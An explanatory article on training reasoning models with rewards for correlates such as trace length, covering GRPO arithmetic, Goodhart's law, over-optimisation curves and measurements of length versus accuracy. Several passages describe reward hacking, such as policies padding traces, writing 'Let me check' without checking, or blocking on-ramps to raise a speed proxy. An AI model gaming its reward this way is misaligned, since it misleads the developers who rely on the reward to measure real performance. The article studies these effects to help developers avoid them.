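# What happens when reasoning models are trained on correlates of good performance

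## Reasoning models, reward signals and what it means to reward a correlate

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. A trace for a hard competition problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Traces may contain false starts, recalculations and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check".

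Models that write longer traces or check their work more frequently often score higher on benchmarks. Some developers have therefore rewarded these features in training, hoping to improve accuracy. Most published experiments of this kind train open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one.

### Training on correct answers

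In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning that it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each question. During training, the developer repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring responses more probable. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the model produces a response token by token, but the score is a single number for the whole response.

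An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, added a format reward for placing the trace between the required tags. Neither reward contains a term for long or careful reasoning, but DeepSeek's traces still grew longer. Over the training of its R1-Zero model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the count of reflective words such as "wait" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) tried rewarding length directly after failing to reproduce DeepSeek's result from instruction-tuned models.

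DeepSeek trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that remains in wide use. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages it:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four responses to one question, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right response gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one of the four is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, point out. (They also add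 a small constant to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero.)

All the tokens in a response share the same advantage. If a correct response contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the decisive step. A model's writing habits can therefore drift even when the reward depends only on the outcome. The original algorithm also averages over response length, which adds a separate bias.

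If the developer now adds a bonus of 0.5 for a long trace, and one right and one wrong response are long, the rewards become 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The short correct answer gets less than half the reinforcement it had before.

The effect is larger when all four answers are right, a case where correctness alone gave no update. If two of the four traces are long, the bonus gives the long ones +1 and the short ones −1, which is as strong as the signal that separated right from wrong in the first example. Cutting the bonus from 0.5 to 0.01 makes almost no difference, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. The same arithmetic applies when all four answers are wrong, so the update then reinforces long wrong answers. A bonus with a negligible-looking coefficient can therefore still dominate the update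 on questions that the model always or never solves.

### Watching a correlate, selecting by it and training on it

A correlate is a measurable feature of a trace that tends to occur with correct answers but is not itself correctness. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as correlated if its correlation with the true reward is above zero over behaviour sampled from a "base policy", the policy before anyone optimises the proxy. People tend to overlook the base policy. The correlation depends on the distribution of responses as well as the feature, so it gives no information about responses that the base policy almost never writes.

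A developer can monitor a correlate, use it to select answers, or include it in the training reward. DeepSeek monitored one when it counted reflective words without rewarding them. To select answers, a developer can sample n finished answers from a fixed model and keep the one that scores best on the correlate, which is called best-of-n sampling.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how far apart these uses are. A model gives one of three outputs:

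| Output | Probability | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, which could represent length. When outputs are only observed, reward tracks quality well, with a correlation of 0.88, because the first two outputs make up nearly all of the sample. Selecting the highest-reward output from four samples raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, since the third output seldom appears among four. Training until the reward is maximized moves all the probability to the third output, and quality drops to 0.40.

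Heavy selection also does damage. With 100 samples, the third output is chosen 87% of the time and average quality falls to 0.47. But the model hasn't changed: it still writes the third output 2% of the time, the correlation across its responses is still 0.88, and the developer can go back to choosing among four. With n samples, an output with probability p can be chosen at most n × p of the time.

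Training has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and the next batch of responses comes from the updated policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the difference using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n sampling, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning with no constraint on how far the policy could move.

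Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained to increase average speed controlled a few autonomous cars and used them to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, but commuters behind the blockage never got to work. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving would not have exposed the flaw.

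### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is older than machine learning. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in writing about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

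Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. With trace length as the proxy and correctness as the goal, they look like this:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so a high proxy value brings noise with it. The longest of eight traces may be the most thorough, or it may just ramble.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Length may go with accuracy up to 4,000 tokens and stop doing so at 30,000, where traces loop or hit the token limit.
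- Causal: acting on the proxy does not move the goal. A careful method makes a trace both longer and more often right, but padding a careless trace leaves it careless.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy. A model able to recognise that a counter scores its traces could write filler for the counter.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection pressure is enough to produce the regressional and extremal cases, while the causal case needs an intervention. This distinction matters when choosing between selection and training. If careful work makes answers both longer and more likely to be correct, the longest finished answer still tends to be a careful one. But training on length changes how the model writes its traces, and adding words is usually easier than reasoning better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, make the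 same point about surface features in general.

The adversarial label fits less well. A policy can learn to pad its traces without representing the counter internally, simply because padded responses scored higher and training reinforced them. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but they were writing in 2022 about models derived from GPT-3.

In simple models, noise in a proxy cannot by itself cause optimization to reduce true quality. If the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that expected quality rises with the proxy at a rate of Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, each extra unit of proxy raises expected quality by half a unit. A fall in accuracy therefore suggests that one of the other mechanisms is involved.

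### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, also produced the curve most people now think of when they talk about reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised a policy against a proxy, tracking the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

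The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score R with two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The best-of-n gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their peaks were later and higher. The best-of-n formula, fitted on n up to 1,000, also predicted results at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better will keep scoring longer answers higher past the point where length helps.

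Later work has repeatedly found the same shape. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written grading criteria, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy rose to 72%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same inverted U in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. DeepSeek found that the score from its helpfulness model rose as performance on CodeForces programming problems fell. It did not use learned reward models in its reasoning rewards, including those that grade individual steps.

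Still, the inverted U is common but not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but preserves the ranking, so selecting by the proxy does no harm. The paper also lists other shapes that theory allows, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Nearly all the evidence for the inverted U comes from learned or written graders of general responses. A token count is a much cruder measure, so the curve is a weak guide to what a length reward will do.

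### What can happen to the correlation

The correlation may hold: after training on length, longer traces are still more often right, and accuracy has gone up as well.

The correlation between the proxy and performance may vanish during training. In the visual-reasoning experiment with a length reward, responses became much longer while benchmark accuracy stayed about flat. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, rewarded surface features. The proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat, and the correlation between them was near zero. However, a correlation can also vanish simply because the proxy stops varying, as length does if training drives every trace to the token limit.

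The correlation between trace length and correctness may reverse, so that the longest traces are most often wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), showed when to expect this in a simple model where the proxy is the goal plus an error. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal (formally, if the error has a thicker power-law tail), the correlation turns negative among the top values of the proxy.

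The correlation may also survive after the feature stops reflecting the same behavior. After training has rewarded the phrase "Let me check", it might still accompany correct answers, but with no check following it. The correlation coefficient would still be high, so detecting the change would require reading the traces or testing whether the answer depends on the text after the phrase.

None of these outcomes shows what happened to accuracy. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a case where the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. As the proxy threshold rises, the average goal value among cases above it rises without limit, while the correlation between proxy and goal in those cases shrinks to zero. They call this benign Goodhart. A weakening correlation is therefore a reason to check accuracy, but it doesn't prove harm.

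Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In their language-model experiment, which used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, that score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 when nothing kept the policy close to its starting point. The base policy is too weak a baseline for reasoning models, because training on correct answers alone already raises accuracy. A model trained with an added length reward could improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would have without the length reward. Detecting this requires a control run trained on the outcome reward alone.

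## Measuring how trace length relates to accuracy before rewarding it

The case for a length reward usually starts from the observation that longer traces are more accurate. That can refer to three different comparisons:

- Between models or training checkpoints: whether those that write longer traces on average also answer more questions correctly.
- Between questions: whether the questions that draw longer traces are the ones the model tends to get right.
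- Within a question: whether, among one model's responses to the same question, the longer ones are more often right.

The signs can differ in a single set of data. Suppose a developer takes an early and a late checkpoint from one training run, and samples four responses from each to an easy question and to a hard one:

| Checkpoint | Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average length | Accuracy |
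|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Easy | 2, of 400 tokens | 2, of 600 tokens | 500 | 50% |
| Early | Hard | 1, of 600 tokens | 3, of 1,000 tokens | 900 | 25% |
| Late | Easy | 3, of 1,000 tokens | 1, of 3,000 tokens | 1,500 | 75% |
| Late | Hard | 2, of 4,000 tokens | 2, of 8,000 tokens | 6,000 | 50% |

Average trace length and accuracy rise together across checkpoints, from 700 to 3,750 tokens and from 37.5% to 62.5%. Across questions, length and accuracy are negatively related, because the hard question has longer traces and more errors. They are also negatively related within each question, since the right answers are shorter than the wrong ones in every row.

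Pooling all the responses from one checkpoint mixes the last two comparisons, and the result can have the wrong sign. If the late checkpoint's right answers were instead slightly longer than its wrong ones on both questions, at 1,600 tokens against 1,200 on the easy question and 6,500 against 5,500 on the hard one, the averages in the table would stay the same. But across all eight responses, right answers would average 3,560 tokens and wrong ones 4,067. Right answers would be shorter on average overall, despite being longer on each question, because the hard question has the longest traces and two of the three wrong answers.

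### Comparisons between models and between questions

Accuracy does rise with trace length from one checkpoint to the next, so it's easy to see why people treated longer traces as a way to improve models. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, the third report from the STILL project, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning. Its responses started at around 500 tokens and grew steadily, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 traces, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1. Its average response length on AIME rose from 2,202 to 15,507 tokens, and its accuracy from 3.33% to 33.33%.

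In a counterexample from the same report, fine-tuning that 7B model on 5,000 synthetic traces, built to include reflection and verification, nearly doubled its response length on the MATH benchmark, from 630 to 1,151 tokens, while accuracy fell from 47.04% to 19.72%. Comparing two checkpoints can't isolate the effect of length, because they differ in every parameter. Chen and colleagues call the growth in length "a consequence, not a cause" of better performance.

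The relation is reversed between questions. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses per question from four open models and split the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. On competition mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces) averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third, 13,300 on the middle third and 15,700 on the hardest. This is consistent with long reasoning being useful on hard questions, but it doesn't show that a longer answer to a particular hard question would have been better.

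### Right and wrong answers

The simplest measurement, and the one most developers would try first, is the average length of right answers against that of wrong ones. Chen and colleagues report it for three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1:

| Model | MATH, right | MATH, wrong | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,792 | 10,485 | 6,987 | 13,401 |
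| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,295 | 14,442 | 7,634 | 19,420 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3,619 | 10,720 | 8,059 | 14,696 |

Wrong answers are between 1.8 and 4.4 times as long as right ones. Longer answers don't go with higher accuracy across models either. On AIME, weighting the lengths of right and wrong answers by each model's accuracy gives an average of about 11,600 tokens for the 1.5B model, which answers 28.67% of the questions correctly, and 10,000 for the 32B model, which answers 70.42% correctly.

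However, these averages pool easy and hard questions. On MATH the 7B model gets 92.66% right, so its wrong answers must come disproportionately from hard questions, which lead to long traces anyway. Hassid and colleagues split their results by difficulty. For the 32B model, wrong answers were longer than right ones by 8,800 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics questions, by 6,400 on the middle third and by only 1,400 on the hardest third. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the gap vanished or slightly reversed on the hardest third for all four models. So difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the pooled gap, but not all of it.

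Holding the question itself fixed is a cleaner test. Hassid and colleagues also took the shortest, the longest and a random one of the 20 responses to each question, leaving out any response that hadn't finished its reasoning within 32,768 tokens. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was:

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
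| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Each competition has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and the smaller gaps mean little. In the larger gaps, the longest response does much worse than a typical one, while the shortest does somewhat better. In every row, the longest response falls further below typical accuracy than the shortest rises above it.

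This fits with evidence that, within a question, accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) rescaled trace lengths on each AIME question to run from 0 to 1 and found this pattern for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A single correlation coefficient would not show the initial rise.

Token limits are another possible explanation for the gap, since a response cut off before it gives an answer counts as wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested this on six mathematics benchmarks. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but longer responses were also wrong more often among those that finished. The effect was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained only by imitation. Truncation therefore isn't the whole explanation, but difficulty could be, because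 the analysis pools questions and harder ones may lead to both longer responses and more errors.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation most carefully, in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They drew 16 traces per question from ten models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and on GPQA-Diamond. They subtracted each question's average length from the length of its traces, did the same for correctness, and correlated the two differences. For most of the models, longer traces were less accurate, most reliably on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones, some of the DeepSeek models did better with longer traces. For most of the models, the 16 traces came from four different sampling temperatures. Temperature should also have been held fixed, because it can affect both length and accuracy.

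### Carrying a correlation from one model to another

A developer might hope to look up the relation for a well-studied model and reuse it. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, give a reason not to. They sampled three responses to each of 150 MATH questions from four models, sorted each model's 450 responses by length, and measured accuracy in each tenth:

| Model | Shortest tenth | Best tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
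|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks in the third and fourth tenths of trace length and then collapses. Qwen3's accuracy falls from 100% to 68.9% and then recovers, though Zhai and colleagues describe it as essentially flat because its longest tenth is not far below its best. Each tenth holds only 45 responses, so Qwen3's recovery from 31 right answers to 38 might be noise, but the collapse in DeepSeek-R1 is far too large to be noise.

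They interpret an unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the model has difficulty with the question. They think Qwen3 writes long traces whether or not it has difficulty, so a long trace from Qwen3 is much weaker evidence of it.

Suppose a developer decides, based on DeepSeek-R1's results, to penalise traces longer than about 2,500 words. This would penalise roughly the longest fifth of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 53% of which are correct. For Qwen3, the same threshold would penalise about two fifths of responses, 75% of which are correct.

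Two problems make the study's details less trustworthy. It pools questions, so part of each curve reflects question difficulty. It also capped responses at 8,192 tokens but reports an average of 8,898 words for Qwen3's longest tenth of responses, which can't be right if both figures are in the stated units. This makes it hard to tell how many of the longest responses hit the cap.

Other work also finds that the relation depends on the model and the task. When Feng and colleagues used length to pick one answer out of 64 on AIME 2025, choosing the shortest helped most models but not gpt-oss-120B. On hard programming tasks, the relation can reverse, so that traces with more reasoning steps succeed more often. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), which counted steps rather than tokens, reports rank correlations between step count and success of 0.79 for one model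 and 0.22 for OpenAI's o3-mini, and only a weak relation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer training a newer one should expect to measure the relation again.

### Why wrong traces run long

A negative correlation between trace length and accuracy within a question doesn't show that length causes errors. Extra tokens might cause them, for instance by giving the model more chances to abandon a correct result, or something else might cause both the extra tokens and the errors.

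Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Re²* that early mistakes make responses both longer and less likely to be correct. They sampled 128 responses per question from two small models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AMC 2023 competition, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. Longer responses were less accurate, both overall and among responses to the same question. In the long responses they read, the model had typically made a critical mistake early on, such as taking a wrong solution path.

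They then tested how much the opening of a response matters. They kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each wrong response and had the model continue from there. For each starting point, they compared the accuracy of the continuations with the model's accuracy from scratch, and counted how often it had dropped by more than 25% or more than 75% in relative terms. For a question the model normally solves 40% of the time, that means falling below 30% or 10%. Larger drops became more common as they kept more of the response. For most wrong responses, accuracy had already dropped substantially at the 20% mark.

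If a bad opening both lowers the chance of success and leads to a long series of repairs, longer traces will be wrong more often, even though neither length nor error causes the other. Rewarding length could then make every trace longer without making good openings more common, and penalizing length wouldn't fix the openings either.

Independent evidence supports the accuracy half of this account. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took AIME 2024 questions that the model could sometimes solve, kept the first 15% of each wrong response, and sampled 16 continuations of each opening. Accuracy fell by nearly 20 points for QwQ-32B and for distilled DeepSeek models, though the test used only ten openings per model.

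The claim that most of the damage happens at the start is less certain. The first 20% of a long trace can itself be long. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, 20% of an average wrong answer is about 3,900 tokens, roughly half the length of an average right one. Wang and colleagues also record the earliest cut at which accuracy crosses the threshold, so a noisy estimate at 20% is enough to count as an early failure.

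In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in failed traces from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they display, the success rate stayed high through the earlier cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low, so the model could still have recovered until well into the trace.

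One of the worked examples in *Re²* is also better explained by a later mistake than by a bad start. In a question about a line tangent to a circle, the short response derives the line's equation once and reaches the correct answer, 77. The long response derives the same correct equation, then rethinks it in coordinates, misplaces two points and continues with a different line. "A mistake, often early" is probably a fairer summary of the evidence than "a bad start". The section on self-verification phrases covers how often such rechecks repair errors.

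The evidence that bad openings lead to long traces is weaker still. It comes from reading individual cases, because the restart test measured the accuracy of the continuations but not their length. Recording both would have taken little extra effort.

Feng and colleagues come closer to isolating the mechanism. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark the abandoned branches in each trace, which are attempts that the reasoning model started and gave up on. The share of steps in these branches predicted errors more consistently than length did, in all ten models and on both sets of questions. They then edited wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, deleting an abandoned branch and sampling eight continuations from the shortened text. Deleting the last abandoned branch raised DeepSeek-R1's chance of reaching the right answer from 9.72% to 23.75%, and gpt-oss-120B's from 16.50% to 27.33%. Deleting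 the first one instead raised it by about eight percentage points in both models.

Replacing a failed branch with a short summary kept most of the gain from removing it in DeepSeek-R1, but almost none for the first branch in gpt-oss-120B. It looks as though the content of a failed attempt continues to harm the model's later reasoning, and trace length partly reflects the number of failed attempts. But removing a branch removes both tokens and bad content, so the edit can't rule out some harm from length itself.

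Feng and colleagues also treat the success of picking answers by length as evidence that length affects accuracy. That goes too far, since picking the shortest answer would work just as well if length were correlated with accuracy but had no effect on it.

### A procedure

GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the within-question comparison is the one that matches it. Write c for correctness (1 or 0), L for length and λ for the weight on a length reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of response i is

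(cᵢ − group mean of c) + λ(Lᵢ − group mean of L)

Anything the responses in the group all share, including the difficulty of the question, drops out. Feng and colleagues correlate the differences between responses that remain.

The within-question correlation also roughly indicates whether rewarding correctness alone would lengthen or shorten traces. Averaging each response's advantage times its deviation from the mean length gives the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of length. On the hard question for the late checkpoint above, that is −1 × 2,000 tokens, so a positive length reward would oppose the outcome reward. This is only a local guide, because training changes parameters that all responses share, and DeepSeek's traces grew under an outcome reward anyway.

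A developer deciding whether to reward or penalise length could proceed as follows.

1. **Sample from the model that will be trained.** Use the training questions, prompt, temperature and token limit, and keep them fixed. The studies above used between 16 and 128 responses per question for their within-question comparisons. More responses help most on questions where right or wrong answers are rare.

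2. **Separate out unfinished responses.** Report the completion rate, then run the analysis with and without them. If the correlation disappears when they are excluded, the token limit was producing it.

3. **Correlate within questions.** Subtract each question's averages from length and correctness before correlating, and plot accuracy against relative length as well, in case the relation bends. Break the results down by difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), for one, finds that length matters mainly on questions the model solves only some of the time.

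4. **Count the questions with no correlation to measure.** Where every response is right, or every response is wrong, length can't predict correctness. A length reward still acts on those questions at full strength. If they make up half the batch, the measured correlation covers only half of what the reward will act on.

5. **Restart from matched openings.** For questions with both right and wrong responses, cut some of each at the same number of tokens and sample continuations. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has a good template for the wrong ones: 131 questions, cuts at every tenth of the response, and 32 continuations per cut. Its cuts are proportional, so they would need changing to fixed token counts. Openings from right responses are needed as a control, and the developer should record the length of the continuations along with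 their accuracy. If bad openings lead to continuations that are both longer and less accurate, length is at least partly a symptom.

6. **Change length while holding the opening fixed.** From the same cut, have the model answer immediately in some runs and continue in others. Zhai and colleagues did the first of these with correct traces, forcing an answer after each step. On average, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the point where the model could already give the right answer. But a crude rule for exploiting this, stopping when two consecutive steps mention the same number, cut DeepSeek-R1's output by 68% and its accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%. Much of a trace may be unnecessary in hindsight without there being an easy way to tell which part. Accuracy on wrong traces needs measuring too, since extra reasoning can only rescue an answer that would otherwise have been wrong.

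7. **Run a small training comparison.** Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, using either the shortest or the longest of ten traces that QwQ-32B had written for each. When they had simply selected among QwQ-32B's own answers, the shortest beat the longest by 14.4 points. After fine-tuning, the model trained on short traces led by 1.9 points, 57.9% to 56.0%. Its traces were only 8% shorter, so this was a mild intervention. They also chose the training traces by length without checking the answers, and the short ones were probably more often right, which could account for some of the lead. A better version would train only on correct traces, matched by question, and check that the two models' lengths had actually moved apart.

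## How length and self-checking change when only correct answers are rewarded

Suppose average trace length rises from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and accuracy rises by 5 points during a run with a length reward. If a control run with only an outcome reward reaches 7,000 tokens and gains 6 points, the length reward added 1,000 tokens and reduced the accuracy gain by 1 point.

Trace length and the amount of reflective wording both change when only correct answers are rewarded, and they don't always increase, so a guess can't replace the control run.

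### What people inferred from DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known run of this kind is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It started from a base model, which is trained only to continue text, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions. Reflective words became more common during training. This looked like the model starting to check its own work, and became known as the "aha moment". Many researchers took the longer traces as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reflect.

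Longer traces and more self-checking have at least two other possible explanations. The base model may already have written reflective phrases, which training only made more common. The training algorithm may also lengthen traces through effects unrelated to reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found support for both explanations.

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" when given 500 questions from the MATH benchmark. In the middle of a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but the answers in which it reflected weren't necessarily more accurate.

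### The length bias in GRPO

The other explanation comes from GRPO's formula. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, A, but the original algorithm also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens, L. Each token therefore counts with a weight of A/L:

| Response | Advantage | Length | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Long, right | +1 | 10,000 | +0.0001 |
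| Short, wrong | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Long, wrong | −1 | 10,000 | −0.0001 |

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the standard policy gradient gives every token the full weight A, however long the response is. Dividing by the length L makes the penalty per token on the long wrong answer a tenth of that on the short one. Training therefore favours long responses among wrong answers and short responses among right answers.

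Sources disagree about which effect is stronger. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions make responses longer because they produce more wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two effects roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of whole responses.

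The number of wrong answers can't determine the net effect on length by itself, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. If right and wrong answers had the same mix of lengths, the two effects would cancel on average at any level of accuracy.

They usually don't have the same mix, and then the division can even reverse the direction of the update. Take two right answers of 3,000 tokens each and two wrong ones of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The wrong answers are longer on average, so without the division the update favours shorter traces. With it, the short wrong answer gets −0.001 per token, the long one −0.0001 and the right ones about +0.0003. If we multiply each weight by the response's distance from the average length and add up the results, the total is now positive, so the update favours longer traces. The main effect is to discourage the short failure. (As before, this is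 only a local guide.)

Some experimental evidence also suggests that wrong answers contribute to the growth. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method that uses the same division by length. The version trained on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than the version trained only on right ones.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation. The advantage becomes

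A = r − group mean

and each token gets the same weight in a long response as in a short one. Liu and colleagues report that this stopped wrong answers from getting progressively longer, while reasoning performance held up. They also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. That score shows that the corrected algorithm can train a good model, but it doesn't measure what the correction contributed.

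So some of the growth in the length of wrong answers was probably an artefact of the formula. Liu and colleagues say only that the bias may have contributed to R1-Zero's growth, and how much it contributed is unknown. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a reason to think the bias affects length more than learning. It compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and the pattern in performance stayed the same under the corrected algorithm.

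Removing the standard deviation also means that a length reward with a small coefficient has a small effect. In the earlier example where all four answers were right and two were long, GRPO gave the long ones an advantage of +1 whether the bonus was 0.5 or 0.01. Dr. GRPO would give them +0.25 with the larger bonus and +0.005 with the smaller one. By comparison, a right answer in a group that is half right gets +0.5.

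Switching to another algorithm doesn't necessarily avoid the length bias. Liu and colleagues checked several popular open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO adapts, and all of them divided by response length even though PPO's formula doesn't. DAPO, another GRPO variant, weights every token equally across all responses (*λ-GRPO*, 2025), so it also removes the discount for long wrong answers. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer and accuracy doesn't improve.

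### Traces can grow or shrink as accuracy rises

The STILL-3 experiments show how much the starting model matters. Chen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with an outcome reward and a format reward, but no reward for length. Its traces grew longer as its accuracy rose.

Chen and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.67% to 39.33%, while its traces got slightly shorter. They suggest that training removed redundant steps the model had picked up from the imitation data. The shortening also fits the measurements in the previous section, where this model's wrong answers on AIME were almost twice as long as its right ones.

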